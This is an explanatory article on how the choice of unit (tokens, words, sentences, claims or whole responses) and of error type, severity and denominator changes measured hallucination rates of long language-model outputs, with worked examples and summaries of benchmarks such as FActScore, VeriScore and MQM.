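# Choosing the Unit of Analysis When Measuring Error Rates of Long Model Outputs

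## What an error rate of a long text is

The error rate of a language model's text is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in which an error could occur. The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one case, such as a token, a sentence, a claim, a whole response or a user. Two people who find the same errors in the same text will report different rates if they pick different units.

The *prompt* is the request sent to a model, and the *response* is the text the model returns. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A *claim* is a short statement that a checker extracts from a response and can judge true or false in isolation. "The canal opened in 1869" is a claim, while "here is some background" is not. False or unsupported claims are often called *hallucinations*, though evaluators define that word in several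 ways.

The error rate of short answers is easy to define. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 6,000 questions, each with a short exact answer such as a date, a name or a number. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so a model that answers 28.0 is wrong. Each response makes a single claim, so the share of wrong claims equals the share of wrong responses, and the obvious error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions.

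The one complication is that models can decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, including refusals. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an error rate of 81%. It answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by the questions the model attempted. On its 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, Claude 3 Haiku refused 64% and got 51% of its attempts wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4% and got 45% wrong. Haiku's error rate is slightly higher when only attempts are counted, but over all the questions, Haiku gave wrong answers to 19% and GPT-4o to 43%.

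### Four rates for a long answer

A long answer can be wrong in several places and right in many others. Take this invented response to a prompt about the Suez Canal:

> The Suez Canal links the Mediterranean Sea with the Red Sea. It opened in 1869 after ten years of construction. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a British diplomat, led the company that built it. Egypt nationalized the canal in 1965.

The response makes six claims about the Suez Canal: what it links, when it opened, how long construction took, who de Lesseps was, what he led, and when Egypt nationalized it. Two details are wrong, because de Lesseps was French and Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956. Suppose the response is 50 tokens long.

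Four rates are in common use. Suppose a test set contains *R* responses, with *T* tokens and *C* claims in total. A checker finds *E* errors, *F* claims are false or unsupported, and *R*₁ responses contain at least one error. The table gives each rate's formula and its value for the Suez paragraph alone, then for a test set made up of that paragraph and three correct responses of the same size.

| Rate | Formula | Suez paragraph alone | With three correct responses |
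|---|---|---|---|
| Error density | 1,000 × *E* / *T* | 40 per 1,000 tokens | 10 per 1,000 tokens |
| Claim error rate | *F* / *C* | 2/6 = 33% | 2/24 = 8.3% |
| Response error rate | *R*₁ / *R* | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Errors per response | *E* / *R* | 2 | 0.5 |

*E* and *F* are equal here because each error makes exactly one claim false. They can differ in other responses. For example, if a response names the wrong person in its opening sentence, that one error can make every later claim about that person false.

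The response error rate depends on how the errors are spread across responses. If the wrong date had occurred in one of the other three responses, the response error rate would have doubled to 50%, while the error density, the claim error rate and the errors per response would have stayed the same. The number of responses with errors and the number of errors also differ in real test sets. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 responses for research on hallucinations in Arabic, contains 1,789 responses with at least one error, a response error rate of 44.7%. Because 396 of those responses have more than one error, the collection contains 2,419 errors, or 0.60 errors per response.

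### How evaluators measure errors

Most published error rates come from the same procedure. An evaluator samples prompts, generates a response to each, finds the errors with the help of people or a second model, counts them and divides.

The sample of prompts has a large effect on the result. For *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual questions, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose these sets because models are likely to fail on them, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. The generation settings also matter. OpenAI reports separate results for its GPT-5 models with web browsing on and off.

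Traditionally, people check responses for errors. The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2025), had professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. This is slow, and a long response may contain dozens of claims, so many evaluators now use a *grader*, a language model that checks the responses of other models. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the o3 model first listed the claims in each response, turning two example sentences about Barack Obama into six claims. It then took the claims in batches of ten and marked each claim true, false or unsure after up to three web searches.

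Both graders and the people who check them make mistakes. For its test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI asked people to judge claims that its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, which they took as a reason to trust it. This is some reassurance, although it comes from the company whose models the grader was scoring.

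The claims that people checked probably had a higher error rate than the claims behind most of the published rates, so the remaining 25% cannot be treated as a margin of error on those rates. If each judgment was simply right or wrong, either the grader or the people called each disputed claim false, so together they must have called at least 25 claims in every 100 false. If the grader found more errors than the people did, as OpenAI's description suggests, it alone must have flagged at least 12.5 in 100. By comparison, the claim error rates in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same card, run from 4.5% to 12.9% for four models.

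A grader's mistakes can also change the measured difference between two systems. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. A system with an actual claim error rate of 5% then scores 7.35% (0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%), and a system with an actual rate of 10% scores 11.7%. The better system still has the lower score, but its measured rate is about five-eighths of the other's instead of half. The ranking is reliable only if the grader is about equally accurate on both systems.

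### Error type, severity threshold and denominator

An error rate depends on what counts as an error, how severe an error must be to be counted, and what the count is divided by. Reports often don't separate these choices, although each can change independently.

An error may be a false statement, a statement that the available source does not support, or a missing statement. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts and write answers from them. They count a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it, and they keep a separate, stricter count of contradicted claims. In the Suez paragraph, the statement about ten years is true, but it is unsupported if the checker works from an encyclopedia entry that omits the length of the construction work. If unsupported claims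 count as errors, the claim error rate then rises from 33% to 50%.

Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt, and they treat factual accuracy as a separate matter. By their definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is inaccurate but has not hallucinated. Some medical evaluations cover more than factual accuracy. The grader in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had instructions to flag any sentence that conflicts with current medical literature or "might otherwise lead to patient harm", so a true but dangerous sentence could be counted as an error.

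Omissions need separate treatment because no token or claim in the response corresponds to them. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, on hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as the absence of important clinical information that the reference text contained and that safe care required. An evaluator can count omissions in the errors per response but can't include them in a claim error rate. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* has its grader look for hallucinations sentence by sentence and for omissions across the whole response, and reports each as an average number per prompt.

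An error rate that leaves out omissions can miss a large part of the problem. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% for models that summarize medical consultations, based on 12,999 sentences annotated by clinicians.

An error rate depends on how severe a problem must be to count as an error. In the EBU's study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any size, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Both figures use the same responses and the same denominator. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a hospital in Japan, lists 19 hallucinations, of which 10 were major, meaning that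 they affected diagnosis or treatment. Counting only major errors would cut any rate from that study nearly in half. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* uses a finer scale, grading safety from 0 to 3 and calling a response unsafe only at level 2 or above.

A severity threshold changes some error rates more than others. Suppose a grader treats the error about de Lesseps's nationality as minor and the error about the date of nationalization as major. Counting only major errors lowers the Suez paragraph's claim error rate from 33% to 17% but leaves its response error rate at 100%.

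The remaining choice is the denominator, and published comparisons often change it together with one of the other choices. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's claim error rate includes minor and major errors, while its response error rate includes only responses with at least one major error. The two figures therefore differ in both unit and severity threshold, and a reader cannot tell from the figures alone how much each difference contributes to the gap between them.

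### What a published hallucination rate may mean

News reports and technical papers use "hallucination rate" for any of these quantities. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5. This is a "grounded" rate from the company Vectara, whose test compares a model's output with a document that the model was given. Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 on hard questions that it had to answer from memory, with correct answers left out of the denominator. The two rates do not contradict each other, and neither is an estimate of how often a typical ChatGPT answer contains an error.

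Everyday phrasing makes the confusion worse. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that AI assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time". The figure is the EBU's share of answers with at least one significant issue, not the share of statements that were false. Many of the issues were not factual errors. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less (2025)*, a press article, makes a similar mistake. OpenAI found that 9.6% of claims from one version of GPT-5 were incorrect, and the article concludes that "roughly one in 10 responses" could contain hallucinations. A response usually makes several claims, so the share of responses with an error can be well above the share of claims that are wrong.

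Specialists don't define error rates consistently either. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular people, places and things, defines two hallucination rates. One is the share of responses, excluding refusals, that fail a basic check against a description of the subject. The other is the number of incorrect facts divided by the highest score the model could have achieved.

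OpenAI has changed how it reports hallucination rates. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, "hallucination rate" meant the percentage of claims with an error. The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026 gives both that percentage and the percentage of responses with at least one error. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "response-level hallucination rate", the percentage of responses with any error, on prompts from conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. Plotting the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra figures on one chart would therefore compare claims from typical conversations with whole responses from unusually difficult ones.

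## Errors per token, word and sentence

To measure error density, an evaluator has to locate the errors. In *span annotation*, a person or a language model marks each stretch of text, or *span*, that is wrong. In the Suez paragraph, an annotator might mark "British" and "1965".

The evaluator can then count either the spans or the words inside them. The Suez paragraph has 38 words, so two spans give an error density of 53 per 1,000 words. The share of words inside spans is 2 of 38, or 5.3%. These figures agree only because each span is a single word. If another annotator marks "a British diplomat" and "in 1965", the error density is still 53 per 1,000 words, but the share of words inside spans rises to 5 of 38, or 13%.

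*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports the share of wrong words in several collections of annotated text, including three collections of summaries with shares of 3.0%, 15.4% and 46.6%. Huang and Lane attribute such differences partly to the models that wrote the text and partly to the annotation guidelines, which favor short spans in some collections and long ones in others. A reader therefore can't tell from these percentages how much worse the summaries in the third collection are.

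The overall share of wrong words also depends on how it is averaged. The mean of the shares for each summary is 29.4%, but pooling the words from all the summaries gives 14.5%, or an average of 9.1 wrong words out of 62.7 per summary. The collection with the highest share has short summaries, so it supplies 55% of the summaries but only 18% of the words, and it raises the first figure more than the second.

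### Where a wrong span begins and ends

Annotators often mark more than the error. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on a hallucination detector, gives the example of an answer about how long ago people first made collages. Only a small part of the answer contradicts Wikipedia, but the annotation covers a much longer phrase.

Many guidelines ask for the smallest possible span, but they define "smallest" differently. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) has a language model select the shortest text whose removal eliminates the error. In the last sentence of the Suez paragraph, that is "1965". *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector that scores every token of an answer. It also asks for minimal spans, but if the error is a single value, it has annotators mark the smallest clause or equation that makes the error understandable.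 That could be "Egypt nationalized the canal in 1965", six words instead of one.

Published figures for agreement between annotators on spans vary widely. A common measure is the number of characters both annotators marked, divided by the number either marked. It was 0.83 for *HalluTruthQA-4K*, but reviewers there checked spans that experts had already marked, which probably raised the agreement. For *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team annotated answers from scratch, and its overlap with the official spans averaged 0.43. The team lacked the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines, so 0.43 probably understates how well two trained annotators would agree.

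Annotators sometimes disagree about whether there is an error at all. In the data behind *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which covers text about images, 80–86% of the marked characters were marked by only one of three annotators. Annotators differed on whether to mark correct descriptions attached to wrongly identified features, and general knowledge that was correct but hard to verify.

It is easier to find an error than to agree on where it starts and ends. Huang and Lane used GPT-5-mini to find errors, and its spans overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. The spans that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short missed an average of 31. Counting spans is therefore more reliable than counting the words inside them, although annotators can still disagree about whether a bad sentence contains one span or two.

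### Wrong dates and wrong numbers

A wrong date is one error, but it may be several tokens. If a model writes the date "1965" as four single-digit tokens, the error adds four to a count of wrong tokens, while a one-token wrong name adds one. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that the median wrong span was six to eight tokens long in responses from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two older models.

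Snel and Oh's results also give a reason to count each wrong span once. They tested whether a model's uncertainty about a token indicates that the token is wrong. In nearly 80% of random pairs, the model was more uncertain about the first token of a wrong span than about a correct token. For later tokens in the span, the figure was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The rest of the span seems to follow from its first token, so the later tokens are hard to count as separate mistakes.

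Some evaluators count wrong tokens. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), on translation from English to Croatian, counts the tokens that errors cover and adds one imaginary token for each omission. The token error rate therefore includes omissions, but a missing word has the same weight as a missing phrase.

Token scoring can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a set of tasks that each have one exact long answer, such as the product of two matrices. If an entry should be 135 and the model writes −130, scoring by token or character may give credit for the matching digits. SALT instead scores "evaluation units", the smallest parts that are meaningful on their own, such as one matrix entry. A unit is correct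 only if it matches the reference exactly.

SALT compares units by position, so a single omission can count as several errors. Suppose the correct list is 4, 7, 9, 2, 5 and a model leaves out the 7. Three of the four numbers it writes are then in the wrong position and count as errors. Amit and colleagues tried an algorithm that realigns the lists, and it raised the scores. They kept scoring by position for their main results because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is often as bad as a wrong value. Scoring by position makes sense for matrices but not for most prose, where leaving out one sentence doesn't make the next one false.

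### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Suppose a solution to a math problem gives 12 × 15 as 170, adds 20 to get 190, and halves that to get 95. The product should be 180, so all three results are wrong, but only the multiplication is a mistake.

Min and colleagues' annotation rules allow two counts. Under the rule for multiple errors, annotators mark an error and any error it causes separately, which gives three errors here. Under the rule for ambiguous steps, they mark the original error and mark a later step only if it adds an independent error, which gives one. If the solution is 60 tokens long, its error density is 50 per 1,000 tokens with three errors and 17 with one. The rule for ambiguous steps is meant for edge cases, but as written it applies to any step that follows from a wrong assumption.

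Errors also lead to further errors when later content doesn't logically depend on earlier content. On SALT, Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the units so far were wrong, the next unit was correct only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, they edited partial answers in a task where models translate DNA sequences by a fixed rule, so each unit depends only on the input. Adding errors made the next unit less likely to be correct, and fixing errors made it more likely, though the effect was smaller.

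### Tokens, words and characters

A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Models often have different tokenizers, so the number of tokens in the same text can vary between models.

Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 words. A's text has 1,250 tokens and 8 errors, while B's has 1,600 tokens and 9 errors. B looks better per 1,000 tokens, with 5.6 errors to A's 6.4, but per 1,000 words A has 8 errors and B has 9. An evaluator can convert errors per token to errors per word by multiplying by the number of tokens per word, which is 1.25 for A and 1.6 for B. Running the same tokenizer over both texts also puts them on a common scale.

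Words are a poor common unit across languages because word counts can differ greatly between them. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) notes that ISO 5060, the international standard for evaluating translations, allows evaluators to count characters or lines instead for this reason.

### Severity-weighted errors per word in translation

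Translation evaluators often use a framework called *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM, which weights errors by severity and divides them by the number of words. In the default version that Lommel and colleagues describe, a neutral issue costs 0 penalty points, a minor error 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25:

Penalty per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words

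If the wrong nationality in the Suez paragraph is a minor error and the wrong date is a major one, the paragraph has 6 points in 38 words, or 158 per 1,000 words. Scoring factual errors this way extends MQM beyond its original purpose, since "accuracy" in MQM means that a translation matches its source, not that it is factually correct.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports a machine translation of a 147-word text that received 41 error points, or 27.9 per 100 words, for a quality score of 72.1 (100 minus 27.9). This score is not the percentage of the text that is correct, because the same 41 points could come from 41 minor errors or from one critical error and 16 minor ones. A short text can have more points than words, which makes the score negative. *LQM* (2026), which adapts MQM, sets negative scores to zero, so a 40-word translation with two critical errors scores the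 same as one with three.

Many MQM evaluators divide the error total by the length of the source text. All translations of that text then have the same denominator, so a translator can't lower the rate by using more words. An answer to a question has no equivalent source text, so its error density depends on its own length, and padding lowers it.

*Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the denominator matters. Graders that also saw the images gave fewer penalty points than graders that saw only the text, whether the points were divided by words, source characters or segments. This is weak evidence that the denominator is unimportant, because both kinds of grader scored the same pages. When two models answer the same question, they write different texts, so changing the denominator can change which model has the lower error rate.

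Dividing the error count by the number of words assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout the text. Lommel and colleagues, who include developers of MQM, say that neither assumption is true of texts in general. The SALT results suggest that errors in language model outputs aren't independent either. Error density is also unreliable when the sample is small. According to Lommel and colleagues, a stable estimate needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Most single answers are much shorter, so an evaluator has to combine many of them.

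A fixed pass mark per 1,000 words also assumes that readers tolerate errors in proportion to length. If five minor errors are acceptable in 1,000 words, 2.5 are acceptable in 500 and 10 in 2,000. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large institutions how many errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages. The managers accepted more errors in longer texts, but fewer per page. For some long texts, proportional scaling overstated their tolerance by up to 50%. The managers had instructions not to calculate, which may have made their answers less proportional to length, and they gave opinions rather than making decisions about real translations. Still, Lommel and colleagues quote a large translation buyer who had the same experience. One major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample,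 and three or four were enough to fail seven pages.

### Errors per sentence

Evaluators can also score each sentence. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applies MQM to segments, which are usually sentences, and counts at most five errors in each so that long segments don't dominate. A plain sentence error rate counts at most one error per sentence. Huang and Lane, for example, treat a sentence as wrong if any marked span overlaps it.

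Scoring whole sentences removes most of the difficulty with boundaries, because the sentence is wrong whether the error is marked as "British" or "a British diplomat". It can also change which error detector ranks first. When Huang and Lane scored detectors on individual words, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model came first with 0.518 out of 1, and GPT-5-mini came second with 0.498. On sentences, GPT-5-mini came first with 0.691, and the Llama 2 model scored 0.638.

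The weakness of a sentence rate is that it depends on punctuation. Here is an invented answer with ten claims in five sentences:

> The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, and it consists of wrought iron. Workers began building it in 1887, and they finished it in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and it served as the entrance to a world's fair. It has four visitor levels, and it is about 230 meters tall. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, and the Chrysler Building then overtook it.

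Three claims are false: workers finished the tower in 1889, it has three visitor levels, and it is about 330 meters tall. Replacing each ", and" with a period gives ten sentences with the same content.

| Rate | 5 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 2/5 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 3/68 → 44 | 3/63 → 48 |
| Claim error rate | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |

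The sentence error rate falls by a quarter, while the error density rises slightly because the new version is five words shorter. The sentence error rate would have fallen further, from 60% to 30%, if the errors had been in three different sentences of the original. In general, splitting every two-claim sentence in half never raises the sentence error rate and can lower it by up to half.

Models also write bullet points, headings and tables, which often have no periods. One sentence-splitting program may treat a list of eight items as one sentence, and another may treat it as eight. Error rates per sentence, including those for clinical notes, are therefore comparable only if the texts have similar formatting and the evaluator splits them the same way.

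### Finding errors and planning checks

Marking suspicious spans helps with correcting a text. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to math problems and let it try again up to three times. It corrected 16.9% of them without marks, 19.1% when their detector marked suspicious paragraphs, and 19.9% when it marked suspicious tokens. Marking the actual errors raised the rate only to 20.3%, so most of the benefit came from knowing roughly where to look. The advantage of token marks over paragraph marks was larger on the first attempt, when GPT-4o-mini corrected 11.4% of the solutions with token marks and 8.9% with paragraph marks.

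Error density is also good for estimating checking work when someone will read every line. Suppose an editor receives a 5,000-word draft from a model that makes 4 errors per 1,000 words on similar drafts. The editor can expect to correct about 20 errors. If the draft has 250 sentences and the model's sentence error rate is 6%, those errors will be in about 15 sentences.

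## Errors per claim

Splitting the sentences of the Eiffel Tower answer changed its sentence error rate but not its claim error rate, because the answer still made the same ten claims. But a person or a model has to extract the claims from a text, and two extractors can produce different lists.

### How claim-based scoring works

Most claim-based methods have five steps. Take the second sentence of the Suez paragraph, "It opened in 1869 after ten years of construction."

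1. An extractor, usually a language model, splits the sentence into "It opened in 1869" and "Its construction took ten years."
2. The extractor rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The first becomes "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", because nobody can check a claim about "it".
3. A search program looks for evidence in an encyclopedia, on the web or in a document that the evaluator supplies.
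4. A grader reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
5. The evaluator divides the number of claims that failed by the number of claims.

Papers usually report *factual precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The claim error rate is one minus factual precision.

### From FActScore to Claimify

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three models for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. One group of annotators corrected lists of claims that a language model had drafted, and a second group labeled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A response's factual precision is *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of claims it makes and *s* is the number that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it didn't decline. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%,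 and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Their claim error rates were therefore 57.5%, 41.7% and 28.5%.

These rates count irrelevant claims as errors. This affects Perplexity AI most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its error rate would be about 15%, roughly half the published figure, while ChatGPT's would fall only to about 35%.

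SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies by checking claims with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references, and removes claims that seem irrelevant to the question. A language model then searches for evidence, using the results of each query to write the next. Wei et al. also introduced F1@K, a score that combines factual precision with the number of supported claims.

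Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check sometimes removed claims that could be checked, while its extraction step kept opinions and figures of speech. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable claims*, meaning descriptions of an event or state that a reliable source could confirm or refute. It shows the extractor the neighboring sentences, so a single step can extract a claim and make it understandable on its own. It then uses the claim as the search query. Three annotators compared the two methods' claims for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

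Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*) adds a check for ambiguity. It first drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and cuts the unverifiable parts from the others. It then looks for sentences with more than one meaning. For example, a sentence may say that AI has improved solar power and farming at two companies, without making clear whether each company did both. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with the three models Metropolitansky and Larson tried. Finally, Claimify writes out the claims, with any inferred context in brackets.

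Making a claim stand alone takes more than replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A grader might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. They compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. The verdicts differed for 11.5–13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine, and Claimify did only slightly better than the older methods. They searched for evidence separately for each version, so different search results probably explain some of the changes in verdict.

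### Splitting one sentence in three ways

The third sentence of the Suez paragraph says that Ferdinand de Lesseps, a British diplomat, led the company that built the canal. Only "British" is wrong. The table shows three ways to split the sentence and the resulting claim error rates, with the rest of the paragraph split as before.

| Claims extracted from the sentence | Sentence alone | Whole paragraph |
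|---|---|---|
| De Lesseps, a British diplomat, led the company that built the canal. | 1/1 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| De Lesseps was a British diplomat. De Lesseps led the company that built the canal. | 1/2 = 50% | 2/6 = 33% |
| De Lesseps was British. De Lesseps was a diplomat. De Lesseps led the company that built the canal. | 1/3 = 33% | 2/7 = 29% |

All three lists are faithful to the text, and none is obviously the right one. Splitting claims until they can't be split further doesn't help, because there is no clear place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits naturally into one claim for each state, but an extractor could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

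A more practical rule is to split only where the verdicts could differ. The extraction prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) includes an instruction to split phrases joined by "and" if either part could get a different label. This rule would separate the two states, and also "British" from "diplomat" if the extractor treated them as joined. The extractor must keep details such as dates and quantities, but the prompt doesn't specify whether they should become separate claims.

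In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the method of splitting text into claims affects FActScore. They extracted claims in seven ways from biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models, and computed every score with the same grader. The table gives four of the seven results as claim error rates.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Average claim error rate | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
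|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the fewest claims | 20.2 | 67.0% | 45.2% | 48.6% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 64.7% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Prompt with the most claims | 43.5 | 67.0% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Grammar-based parser | 33.2 | 75.9% | 64.4% | 63.2% |

The parser raises the average error rate by about 10 percentage points and ranks ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4. Much of this comes from the parser's own mistakes. It splits sentences by grammar, and a language model turns the pieces into full sentences, producing claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims follow from the original text, compared with 94–98% for the other methods. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the original sentence and discarding any that don't follow from it, so that the extractor's mistakes don't count against the model that wrote the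 text.

The six methods that prompt a language model agree much better. Their average error rates are between 64.7% and 67.0%, and GPT-4 does better than ChatGPT under all of them. Individual models' rates vary more, by up to 6 points for Alpaca 13B, so a difference of a few points between two papers that used different prompts means little.

More claims didn't lead to a lower error rate. The prompt that produced the most claims and the one that produced the fewest both gave 67.0%. Finer splitting can isolate an error, as it does with "British", but it can also repeat the error in several claims. The number of errors per response changes much more with the choice of prompt. At these rates, the same biographies contain an average of about 13 false or unsupported claims under the prompt with the fewest claims and 29 under the prompt with the most.

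The number of claims varies more between extractors when the text is complicated. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three extractors on 157 biographies by ChatGPT and 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business and virology. RefChecker writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. The paper's own method, also called TriQua, does the same but attaches details such as dates and places as *qualifiers* and scores each one separately. For the biographies, RefChecker produced 21 claims per text, VeriScore produced 23, and TriQua produced 36 scored units. For the GPT-4 answers, the figures were 26, 53 and 76.

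TriQua's separate scoring deals with the problem in the first row of the Lesseps table, where one wrong detail makes a long claim fail. Its scores for the biographies differed from scores based on human labels by about 8 percentage points on average. When Liu and colleagues scored each claim together with its qualifiers, the difference was 9–10 points. This is only modest evidence for finer splitting, because the human labels came from FActScore's annotators, who had also split the text finely.

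### Opinions, hypotheticals and trivia

If the denominator of the claim error rate is the number of cases in which a factual error could occur, it should exclude opinions, hypotheticals and figures of speech, because they can't be false in the way a date can. Including them can raise or lower the rate, depending on how the grader treats them.

Song and colleagues give the example of an answer about why beetroot is red. VeriScore extracts four claims from it. One says that betacyanins, the red pigments in beetroot, are a type of anthocyanin. This is false because they belong to a different family, so the claim error rate is 1/4, or 25%. SAFE's extractor adds two more claims, that betacyanin is a "special helper" and that it is like a superhero cape. The rate becomes 3/6, or 50%, if the grader finds no support for these two claims, and 1/6, or 17%, if the grader accepts them.

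Even biographies contain some subjective statements. When Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims, five were subjective, including praise for an actor that the system had copied from a journalist. Later methods often exclude such statements. *MAD-Fact* (2025), for example, filters out instructions, suggestions and subjective statements before checking begins.

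The exclusion has two drawbacks. One is that extractors may drop factual content by mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Annotators had found at least one factual claim in 63% of the sentences. The table shows how often three of the methods extracted something from sentences with and without a factual claim.

| Method | Sentences with a factual claim | Sentences without one |
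|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% |

SAFE extracts claims from nearly every sentence, while VeriScore misses about a third of the sentences that contain facts. Skipping sentences biases the claim error rate only if their claims are wrong more or less often than the rest, which this test didn't measure. Claimify best balances including sentences that contain facts with leaving out those that don't, but its developers also designed the test.

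The second cost is that a method extracting only verifiable claims would leave out advice. It would skip the instruction "Take two tablets every hour", however dangerous the dose. An evaluator of medical answers would have to score such instructions separately.

A rule against unverifiable claims doesn't exclude trivial ones. For example, SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. This claim is verifiable and true, and enough claims like it would lower the claim error rate.

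Verifiable claims can still be hard to verify. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from model responses against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. The claim error rate is therefore 45% if every unsupported claim counts as an error, and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do. For one claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, Song and colleagues searched extensively and found no evidence either way. Inconclusive claims are more common outside biographies, where statements are longer and often link a cause to an effect. In samples of 200 claims, the average length was 7 words for biographies and 12 for explanations written for laypeople.

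The number of verifiable claims per sentence also depends on the task. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when continuing passages from nonfiction books, 0.92 when answering ordinary chatbot prompts, and 0.03 when writing stories. A claim error rate for stories would be based on about one claim in every 33 sentences.

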